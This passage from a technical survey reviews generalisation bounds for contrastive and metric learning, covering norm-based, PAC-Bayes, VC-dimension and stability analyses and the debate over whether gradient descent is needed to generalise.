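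Lei and colleagues measure the change by the largest movement of any score instead. They split the n tuples into nN triplets, each consisting of an anchor, a positive and one negative. Suppose that a list of score vectors covers all encoders in the class to within r on every triplet. Applying the loss to each entry gives a list that covers the losses to within r, so the losses need no longer a list than the scores do. Up to logarithms, the logarithm of the list's length is at most

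nN · (complexity of the scores on nN triplets)² / r²

The complexity of the scores typically shrinks like 1/√(nN), so its square cancels the factor nN. The bound then falls to order √k/√n, and the number of negatives appears only inside logarithms. If the training loss is zero, the bound improves to order k/n.

This result is about the number of tuples. Each tuple uses N + 2 inputs, so if no two tuples share any, the number of inputs required still grows in proportion to N.

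### Where the number of outputs stays

The factor √k comes from a different step. To pass from similarities to single outputs, Lei and colleagues use a contraction lemma that gives each output its own random signs, whereas the true complexity uses the same signs for all outputs. The lemma therefore allows each column to fit a separate pattern, which makes a wide embedding look more flexible than it is.

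Their result for linear encoders shows how this interacts with the choice of norm. They cap the (2,p)-norm of the weights, which raises the column lengths to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. This covers the (2,1)-norm at p = 1 and the Frobenius norm at p = 2, and it approaches the (2,∞)-norm as p grows. The bound is proportional to the cap times a factor that depends on k. For k columns that all have length a:

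| Norm | Its value | Factor in the bound | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1)-norm | ka | about √log k | ka√log k |
| Frobenius norm | √k · a | √k | ka |
| (2,∞)-norm | a | k | ka |

So the bound covers bounded columns but is no tighter for them. If we divide every output by √k, which divides the similarities by k, the bound becomes a²b²√k/√n up to logarithms. Kozdoba and Mannor's sparse bound gives the same result for columns that all point the same way.

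Their Theorem 4 suggests a way to remove the √k. After division by k, each score is an average over the outputs, as ρ is, so the same argument applies if each column is capped separately. The covering step of Lei and colleagues then applies unchanged. For one layer, this should give a bound of order a²b²/(τ√n), in which k and N appear at most inside logarithms. The published contrastive bounds described here are not derived this way.

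Lei and colleagues say their treatment of the outputs improves by a factor of √k on a 2021 bound by HaoChen and colleagues, which adds up the complexities of the k outputs. That is right when one constraint covers all the columns together, such as a cap on the Frobenius norm. With a separate cap on each column and division by k, the comparison reverses, because k terms of size 1/k add up to 1.

### Depth and the norms of the layers

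Lei and colleagues obtain a bound for deep encoders that grows with the square root of the depth and with the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. This product can be very large even when no layer increases the length of its input. A 64 × 64 rotation matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 8, so ten such layers give a product of 8¹⁰, or about a billion.

Hieu, Ledent and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning*, replaced it with a bound in the style of Bartlett and colleagues. For layer i, let sᵢ be the cap on its spectral norm. Let tᵢ be the cap on the (2,1)-norm of the difference between its weights and a reference matrix chosen before training, often the initial weights. With b again the length of the largest input, the main term is

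(b²/√n) · (product of all sᵢ²) · ( Σᵢ (tᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

multiplied by the slope of the loss, which is 1/τ for InfoNCE. For ten rotation matrices of size 64 × 64 and a reference of zero, the factor after b²/√n is about 2,000 instead of a billion.

Hieu and colleagues keep N inside logarithms by collecting every input that appears in any tuple into one auxiliary dataset and building a list of networks that is accurate on each input. The list is also accurate for the losses, because the error in a loss depends only on its largest score error.

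The spectral norms are squared in the bound because a similarity multiplies two outputs of the same network, and an error in the weights affects both. If each of ten layers has a spectral norm of 2, the product of the norms is 1,024 and its square is about a million. Hieu and colleagues remove one of the two products by using the output lengths observed in training. They replace the loss with one that equals the original when all outputs in a tuple are shorter than a limit and rises to its maximum when some output is too long. The bound then contains that limit in place of one product, plus the share of training tuples with an output that exceeds the limit. Another version uses observed lengths in every hidden layer.

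They also give a bound based on network size, in which the norms appear only inside a logarithm. They describe the size as the number of parameters, but in the formula it is the number of units.

| Bound on the gap | Negatives N | Outputs k | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | N | √k | complexity of the encoder class |
| Lei and colleagues | logarithm | √k | √depth, product of Frobenius norms |
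| Hieu and colleagues, with norms | logarithm | through the last layer's norms | spectral norms, (2,1)-distance from the reference |
| Hieu and colleagues, with size | none | through the number of units | number of units |

All four bounds shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of independent tuples, and none becomes tighter when the columns are bounded. The norm bound of Hieu and colleagues uses the norms of the sparse regime for every layer, including the last, so it grows with k if training moves all the columns. None of the four treats the last layer through its longest column, as Kozdoba and Mannor's remark on multi-layer embeddings does.

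Hieu and colleagues compared the bounds on MNIST, using fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and 64 outputs. Their own bound was the smallest, especially for deep and wide networks. But they left out constants and logarithms and did not plot the measured generalisation gap, so the comparison ranks the bounds without showing that any is informative.

In *Generalization analysis with deep ReLU networks for metric and similarity learning*, Zhou, Wang and Zhou (2024) use smoothness assumptions to bound how far the learned metric's pair loss is above the lowest that any metric could reach. They show that, for a hinge loss, the best embedding maps an input to its vector of class probabilities. They build a network that approximates those probabilities and limit its flexibility through its depth and number of nonzero weights.

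The rate contains no norm, but it depends on the number of input features, d. The rate is n to the power −(θ + 1)r/(d + (θ + 2)r), where n is the amount of data, r measures how smooth the class probabilities are, and θ measures how rarely a pair is ambiguous. With d = 784, r = 2 and θ = 1, ten times as much data would lower the bound by about 1%.

### Tuples that share inputs

The bounds above assume that no two tuples share an input. In practice, people form tuples from a fixed pool and reuse each input many times. Treating these tuples as independent would make a bound look much tighter than it is, as it would with the 1.8 billion pairs of digit images.

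Hieu and Ledent (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings*, handle this for labelled data. They estimate the expected loss with a U-statistic, which is the average loss over all valid tuples in the pool. If the pool is shuffled and cut into tuples that do not overlap, the average loss over these tuples is an average of independent terms. The U-statistic is the mean of such averages over all shuffles, so it is at least as reliable as the average over one set of non-overlapping tuples.

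For a class with n₊ members and n₋ non-members in the pool, the number of non-overlapping tuples is the smaller of n₊/2 and n₋/N, rounded down. With 60,000 images spread evenly over ten classes, this gives 3,000 tuples per class for N = 10 but only 54 for N = 1,000. So the number of data points needed can depend strongly on N, even though the number of tuples needed hardly does.

Hieu and Ledent require the estimate to be accurate for each class separately, so their bound grows like one over the square root of the rarest class's probability. If that class makes up one input in 10,000, the factor is 100, although such a class hardly affects the overall loss. The same two researchers prove in *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) that labelled points on the order of the number of classes are enough,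 whatever the class sizes. With a different estimator and enough small classes, this number falls to the order of N.

### Certificates with numbers

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid norms altogether. They concern a random network whose weights come from a distribution Q, and they compare Q with a prior P that does not depend on the data behind the bound. For independent examples and losses between 0 and 1, the average expected loss under Q exceeds the average training loss by at most

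√( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when Q equals P and grows as they move apart. A trained network gets a good guarantee if its weights are easy to describe starting from the prior, even if they are large or dense.

Dependence is again the obstacle, because SimCLR uses the other images in a batch as negatives, so each image affects the losses of the whole batch. *Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning* (van Elst and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) gives two remedies. The first limits how much the losses can change when one image is replaced. For a batch of 250, the formula limits the change in the sum of the losses to about 10 at temperature τ = 1 but about 1,140 at τ = 0.2, because a low temperature lets a single close negative dominate the loss of many tuples. The second replaces the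 sum over negatives with its expected value plus a safety margin. This makes the terms independent, and each has a range of only about 16 at τ = 0.2.

They trained a seven-layer convolutional network with 128 outputs on CIFAR-10 and computed upper limits on the expected loss that hold with 96% probability:

| Temperature τ | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | 7.52 | 8.37 | 9.52 | 15.52 |
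| Earlier bound for dependent tuples | 27.03 | 30.14 | 33.27 | 48.47 |
| Best bound treating each batch as one example | 7.10 | 7.56 | 7.96 | 9.45 |
| Replacing one image | 5.20 | 5.33 | 6.27 | 43.78 |
| Averaging the negatives | 5.54 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 6.22 |
| Measured test loss | 4.95 | 4.64 | 4.26 | 2.71 |

Because two similarities differ by at most 2, the loss has a maximum possible value, and any bound above it is vacuous. At least one of the new certificates is non-vacuous at every temperature, whereas the earlier bound for dependent tuples is always vacuous.

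A stricter standard is the loss of an encoder that maps every image to one point, which is log 250 ≈ 5.52 here. Four of the eight new certificates are below this loss, the best by about 0.3, but none of the four is at τ = 0.2, where the test loss is lowest. The certificates for ranking errors are more informative. They bound the probability that a negative is more similar to the anchor than the positive is, which would be 50% for random similarities. The better certificate is between 9.3% and 12.9%, while the measured errors are between 2.0% and 6.0%.

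These numbers depend on how van Elst and Ghoshdastidar chose the prior. They trained it on 80% of the images and computed the certificates on the remaining 10,000 or so. The divergence was only about 13, so the final network hardly differed from the prior. At τ = 1, the certificate for ranking errors is about 7 percentage points above the measured error, and about 5 points of that gap would remain if the divergence were zero. The certificates therefore resemble an evaluation on held-out images, and show that the network generalises but not which property of its weights is responsible. Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar also trained the network to minimise a PAC-Bayes objective instead of the contrastive loss alone, so the result does not describe unregularised training.

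A low contrastive loss matters mainly if it helps with a later task. Arora and colleagues proved that the contrastive loss gives an upper bound on the loss of a classifier that compares each input with the average embedding of every class. They assumed that the anchor and the positive are independent draws from one class, whereas SimCLR uses two altered copies of one image. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for the distance between the average embedding of an input's positives and the average embedding of its class. This term is zero under the assumption of Arora and colleagues. van Elst and Ghoshdastidar extend this kind of bound to SimCLR. At τ = 0.2, their bound on the classifier's loss is 4.61, compared with 12.59 for an older bound, and the measured loss was 1.75. The new bound is still uninformative, because guessing uniformly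 among the ten classes gives a loss of 2.30.

### Counting labelled triplets

Without limits on the norms, the number of labelled examples needed can grow in proportion to the dimension k. In *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023) consider embeddings that can place each of m data points anywhere in a k-dimensional space. A labelled triplet records which of two points is closer to a third. They prove that on the order of min(mk, m²) labelled triplets are necessary and sufficient to learn to predict the labels of new ones. For 50,000 images and 128 dimensions, mk is 6.4 million. With N negatives, their upper bound grows only by a factor of log(N + 1).

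The proof counts the labellings that an embedding can produce. The label of a triplet is the sign of the difference between two squared distances, which is a polynomial of degree 2 in the mk coordinates of the points. By a theorem from algebraic geometry, M such polynomials can produce at most (8eM/(mk))^(mk) sign patterns, where e ≈ 2.718. Once M reaches 8mk, this is fewer than the 2^M conceivable labellings, so some labelling is impossible. The VC dimension is the largest number of triplets on which every labelling is possible, and the number of examples needed to learn grows in proportion to it. The alternative limit m² applies because m − 1 outputs are enough for any consistent set of comparisons.

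This is consistent with the dimension-free bounds because the two kinds of result measure different things. A label can depend on a difference in distance of one part in a billion, and embeddings with more outputs can produce more such differences. These differences barely change a loss with a limited slope. For InfoNCE, similarity differences much smaller than τ have little effect on the loss.

Requiring a margin has the same effect. If the larger distance in every triplet exceeds the smaller by a factor of more than 1 + α, a random projection to about log(m)/α² outputs preserves the order of the distances, so log(m)/α² can replace k. Alon and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit of order m · log(m)/α². *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) removes the logarithm and proves that m/α² is the right order, as long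 as α is at least 1/√m and 1/√k. For 50,000 images and α = 0.1, m/α² is 5 million, whether the embedding has 128 outputs or 4,096.

The proof reduces the problem to a single output. Suppose that embeddings with margin α could produce every labelling of some set of triplets drawn from m points. Then some embedding fits even random labels. Projecting it onto a random line orders slightly more than half of the triplets correctly, and the excess over half is proportional to α and does not depend on the number of outputs k. But the projection gives only m numbers, one position per point, and these cannot fit random labels that much better than chance if the set has many more than m/α² triplets, so the set must be smaller than that.

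Scaling embeddings to unit length does not replace the margin. Alon and colleagues prove the same min(mk, m²) bound for cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Even with a margin, the factor m remains, because nothing in this setting connects one point's position to another's. The result also gives no guarantee for points outside the original m. The norm bounds contain no m because the encoder computes every position from the input's features with the same weights.

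## How much of the generalisation depends on the optimiser

The norm bounds apply to any embedding with small enough norms, however it was found, so they cannot show what gradient descent contributes. To study that contribution, some researchers derive guarantees from the training steps alone, and others fit the data without gradient descent and check whether the models still generalise.

### Replacing one training example

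A training algorithm is uniformly stable with constant ε if replacing one of its n training examples with another from the same source, then retraining, changes the loss on any input, averaged over the algorithm's random choices, by at most ε. An algorithm that averages n numbers between 0 and 1 is very stable, because one replacement moves the average by at most 1/n. An algorithm that memorises its examples and guesses on everything else is unstable, because its loss on a memorised example jumps when that example is replaced.

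*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) shows that stability limits the generalisation gap. If replacing one training example changes the model's loss on any example by at most ε, the expected gap is also at most ε. The i-th training example is new data for a model trained with a replacement in position i, and that model's loss on it differs from the original model's by at most ε. Averaging over all positions gives the bound. The argument doesn't refer to a class of models, so the number and size of the weights matter only through ε. This basic version limits only the average gap over training sets, whereas a uniform bound holds with high probability for the training set at hand.

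### Why a few small steps keep the gap small

To find ε for stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, Hardt and colleagues compare two runs. Both start from the same weights and go through the positions in their training sets in the same order, but the example at one position differs. Let L be the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the weights, β the fastest rate at which the slope changes, and η the step size. Suppose for now that the loss is convex.

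- With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both runs share. If η is at most 2/β, the step cannot move the two sets of weights further apart.
- With probability 1/n, the step uses the position where the training sets differ. Each run moves by at most ηL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2ηL.

The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2ηL/n per step. Multiplying by L converts distance between weights into difference in loss:

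ε ≤ (2L²/n) · (sum of the step sizes)

With L = 1, n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the limit is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.1 after five. After fifty passes it is 1, which gives no information about a loss between 0 and 1.

A penalty of (μ/2)‖w‖² on the weights w stops this growth. Every step then also pulls the two runs together, so ε stays below 2L²/(μn) however long training lasts, where L includes the slope of the penalty. Without a penalty, the guarantee requires short training or small steps.

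### Pairs that share examples

In an embedding loss, each example enters n − 1 pairs, so replacing one example affects more of the training. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Stability and Optimization Error of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Pairwise Learning*, analyse an algorithm that draws one example per step and pairs it with every earlier draw. If the new draw is the replaced example, all the pairs in that step differ between the two runs. Otherwise, the replaced example makes up 1/n of the earlier draws on average. Each case adds at most 2ηL/n to the expected distance, so the bound on its growth per step doubles to 4ηL/n.

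Going from stability to the gap also doubles the limit, because turning a training pair into a pair of new inputs takes two replacements. The limit on the gap is therefore 8L²/n times the sum of the step sizes, four times the limit for single examples. But the theorem covers the average loss over all pairs that the examples form, and n is the number of examples, so the 60,000 digit images give n = 60,000. Splitting them into independent pairs would give only 30,000.

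Shen and colleagues work out the constants for a linear metric M trained directly with a logistic loss, which is convex in M. For inputs of length at most b, L is 4b² and the step size may be at most 1/(2b⁴). The limit on the gap is then 128b⁴/n times the sum of the step sizes. It doesn't depend on d or k, and M may have any rank. But at the largest permitted step size, each step adds 64/n to the limit for any b. With 60,000 images, the limit passes 1 after about 940 steps. Kozdoba and Mannor needed about 6,000 steps to converge, though with a different loss and large batches.

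Smaller steps tighten the limit but slow down fitting. Shen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off. For convex, smooth pair losses, twice ε plus the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum is at least of order 1/√n in the worst case. An algorithm that never changes its weights is perfectly stable but learns nothing, much as a collapsed embedding has a gap of zero.

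### Losses that are not convex

The loss of an embedding is not convex in A, even when φ(x) = x. A step on a shared example can then push the two runs apart, multiplying their distance by up to 1 + ηβ, and these factors compound. Hardt and colleagues limit the damage by using the fact that the runs are identical until they first meet the replaced example. The chance of meeting it within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. If the step size shrinks like c/t, where t is the step number, the steps are usually already small when the runs separate. For a loss between 0 and 1 and T steps, the best choice of t₀ gives a limit on ε of order

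T^(βc/(βc+1)) / n

The version by Shen and colleagues for pairs differs only in a constant. With L = β = c = 1, n = 10,000 and T = 50,000, the bound on ε is 0.06 for single examples and 0.09 for pairs. With c = 9, the bound for single examples rises to 2.5, so the guarantee is informative only for slow training. With c = 1, the 50,000 step sizes add up to only about 11. The theorem does not cover the constant step sizes that are common in practice.

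The width k of the embedding does not affect this limit if the step size is proportional to k, as in the mean-field setting. For a one-layer sigmoid embedding, the gradient of ρ has length at most b/k in each column, and so at most b/√k over all k columns. L² is therefore proportional to 1/k, and so is β if we smooth the corners of the loss. The limit depends on the weights only through cL² and βc, and k cancels from both.

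Later work has brought the assumptions closer to practice. Embedding losses with thresholds have corners, so they are not smooth. *Stability and Differential Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Pairwise Learning* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2021) gave the first stability analysis of stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth pair losses. Pairing each sampled example with all earlier ones also takes more computation as training goes on. *Simple Stochastic and Online Gradient Descent Algorithms for Pairwise Learning* (Yang and colleagues, 2021) pairs each example only with the previous one and still obtains stability bounds for convex and non-convex losses.

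Many practitioners favour pairs that the current embedding gets wrong over uniform sampling. *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling* (2025) combines stability with a PAC-Bayes argument to give a generalisation guarantee for such sampling when the loss is convex. If the algorithm is stable under a fixed sampling rule, usually the uniform one, the guarantee extends to any other rule, but the bound loosens as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rules grows. *Stability-based Generalization Analysis of Randomized Coordinate Descent for Pairwise Learning* (2025) covers an algorithm that updates randomly chosen coordinates of the weights, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends the stability approach to momentum.

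### A bound that grows with the number of weights

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2020) reach a different conclusion about width in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Descent for Non-Convex Metric Learning*. They combine stability with a uniform bound to study gradient descent on the full training set, for two-class classifiers that may be non-convex in their weights.

With a fixed starting point, the training set determines the final weights, and replacing one example moves each weight only a little. The trained weights therefore almost always land in a small ball around their average over training sets, and a uniform bound is needed only inside that ball. With Q weights and T steps, and leaving out constants and the slopes of the classifier and the loss, the gap is at most

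C · Q · √log(2Q/δ) / n + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)), where C = Σₜ g^(T−t) · ηₜ

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here g is the largest factor by which one step can separate two runs. The number of weights enters once as √Q because every weight has to stay near its average, and again as √Q because a ball in more dimensions needs a longer list to cover it.

Dong and colleagues use the formula to recommend smooth classifiers, losses with gentle slopes, and stopping early, at the first step that reaches the lowest training error. With step size 0.01 and g = 1.01, C grows from about 1.7 after 100 steps to about 21,000 after 1,000.

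They also recommend fewer parameters. For the digit embeddings, going from 1 output to 5,000 raises Q from 784 to 3.9 million. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, the factor Q√log(2Q/δ)/n rises from 0.045 to about 296, although the measured gap did not grow. An upper limit this loose is a poor reason to remove outputs. The factor Q appears because the proof treats every weight as a separate coordinate and ignores that ρ is an average over outputs. The advice is sounder for input features, because the number of examples needed does grow with d when the norms are not capped.

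To put the advice into practice, Dong and colleagues built a method called SMILE, which learns a linear metric and two reference points per class, and classifies an input by its distances to those points. On 12 small two-class datasets it reached an average accuracy of 81.3%, compared with 79.7% for the next best method that ran on all of them, and was best or joint best on eight. SMILE differs from its nine competitors in classifier, loss and stopping rule, so the comparison cannot show that early stopping helped. Training also penalises the squared norms of the metric's weights and the reference points. On one dataset, a stronger penalty shrank the gap, and test accuracy peaked at an intermediate strength.

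Dong and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by training on random subsets of a dataset of 1,000 examples and measuring how far the final weights were from those learned on the whole dataset. The distance was larger for smaller subsets and grew with the number of steps, as the proof predicts. It grew exponentially at first but then levelled off, which they attribute to the weights settling into local minima. The factor C, however, keeps growing whenever g is above 1, so the bound probably exaggerates the harm of long training. Kozdoba and Mannor's runs on the digits support this, since they kept training long after convergence and still found almost no gap.

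### When the target is small and when it is not

In *Dimension Independent Generalization Error by Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), Chen, Liu and Tong study models with more weights than examples. Their algorithm uses each of N examples once, with a constant step size η. They bound the excess loss, meaning how far the expected loss of the trained model is above the lowest possible value. Let w* be the weights that reach this lowest value, and r² the variance of the noise in the gradients. For a convex loss, a start at zero and no penalty, the average of the weights over the run satisfies

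excess loss ≤ 2‖w*‖²/(Nη) + 2ηr²

The first term shrinks as training moves the weights toward the target, and the second is the error added by noisy steps. With ‖w*‖ = r = 1, N = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.04 for any number of weights. A penalty of strength μ would add 8μ‖w*‖², so here the bound is lowest without one.

The guarantee fails if the norm of the target grows with the number of weights. If w* has 15,000 coordinates, all equal to 1, then ‖w*‖² is 15,000 and the first term is 300. For such targets, Chen, Liu and Tong add a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² and assume that the loss curves appreciably in only a few directions. Write hᵢ for the curvature in direction i and aᵢ for the component of w* in that direction. The main term is then four times

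Σᵢ min(μ, hᵢ) · aᵢ²

If every aᵢ is 1 and hᵢ = 1/i², this sum is below 0.2 for μ = 0.01 and below 0.02 for μ = 0.0001, however many weights there are. A weaker penalty reduces this term but requires smaller steps and more examples to control the other terms. The paper concludes that training cannot rely on implicit regularisation alone when the target's norm grows. Its theorems give only upper bounds, so they do not prove that training without a penalty must fail.

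For a linear embedding, the natural target is M, because embedding losses with thresholds are usually convex in M. The Frobenius norm of M does not depend on k but can grow like √d. By this reasoning, adding input features may justify a penalty, but adding outputs does not. Kozdoba and Mannor's experiments fit this pattern, with no penalty for 784 pixels and a penalty for 15,000 word counts. This evidence is only suggestive, because they ran gradient descent on A, not M.

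### Drawing weights at random until they fit

None of these guarantees shows that gradient descent is necessary. A procedure called Guess and Check instead repeatedly draws all the weights at random from a fixed distribution and keeps the first draw whose training loss is below a threshold. According to the volume hypothesis, this should generalise about as well as gradient descent, because weights that fit the data and generalise are far more probable under that distribution than weights that fit the data but do not generalise.

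The evidence from neural networks is mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes two conflicting sets of experiments. Chiang and colleagues found that Guess and Check generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved with width. Peleg and Hein then pointed to confounding factors in those experiments. In their own experiments, Guess and Check did worse than gradient descent, and extra width helped only gradient descent.

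To avoid such confounders, Alexander and colleagues turned to matrix factorisation, where they could prove results. The task is matrix sensing, as in the work of Li and colleagues, but the learned matrix is a product of two or more weight matrices, possibly with a non-linear function between them. The test measurements are all orthogonal to the training measurements. Fitting the training data therefore does not directly constrain the test results, and only a bias towards some solutions over others can help the model generalise.

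Their first theorem shows that, as the weight matrices get wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. Each entry of the product is a sum over many hidden units, so for random weights the entries approach independent normal variables. Orthogonal measurements of such a matrix are also independent, so selecting draws that fit the training measurements does not change the distribution of the others. The theorem holds for linear, tanh and other anti-symmetric activation functions. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix when there are two layers, the activation function is linear and the measurements satisfy restricted isometry. Alexander and colleagues believe the two results together give the first proven case in which gradient descent generalises and Guess and Check does not.

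Depth has the opposite effect. Their second theorem shows that for a linear network, the chance that randomly drawn weights that fit the training data will generalise badly falls in inverse proportion to the depth. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, because small differences in how much each matrix stretches different directions compound. If every layer stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, the ratio after ten layers would be about 58. Random deep networks therefore favour matrices close to rank one even without gradient descent, and the theorem assumes that the true matrix has rank one.

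In experiments on recovering 5 × 5 rank-one matrices from 15 measurements, Guess and Check did worse as width increased, until it performed no better than a random draw. It did better as depth increased, approaching the performance of gradient descent. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh activations, and less well with leaky ReLU.

A proof for wide, shallow factorisations supports the view that the optimiser is responsible for generalisation, while a proof for deep, linear ones supports the volume hypothesis. The first holds the threshold on the training loss fixed, so Guess and Check might still generalise at any given width if the threshold were much stricter. The second does not cover true matrices of higher rank. Neither proof settles the question for practical networks.

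An embedding multiplies A by its own transpose. The theorems do not cover this product, but a small case gives a similar result. Suppose φ(x) = x and the training pairs differ only in the first feature. Guess and Check then selects draws by the first row of A alone. The second row is independent of the first, so the distance gives the second feature a typical random weight. Gradient descent does not change the second row either, but that row stays small if the starting weights are small. So gradient descent's advantage here comes from the small start, and a penalty that shrinks unused weights would provide it too.

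On the digits there are few such unused weights, and the loss of a linear embedding probably has a single minimum in M, so the optimiser matters mainly for reaching it. Random guessing would take too long to find it. Even for 5 × 5 matrices, Alexander and colleagues could not run Guess and Check with the ordinary rectified linear function, because finding a fit took too many draws.
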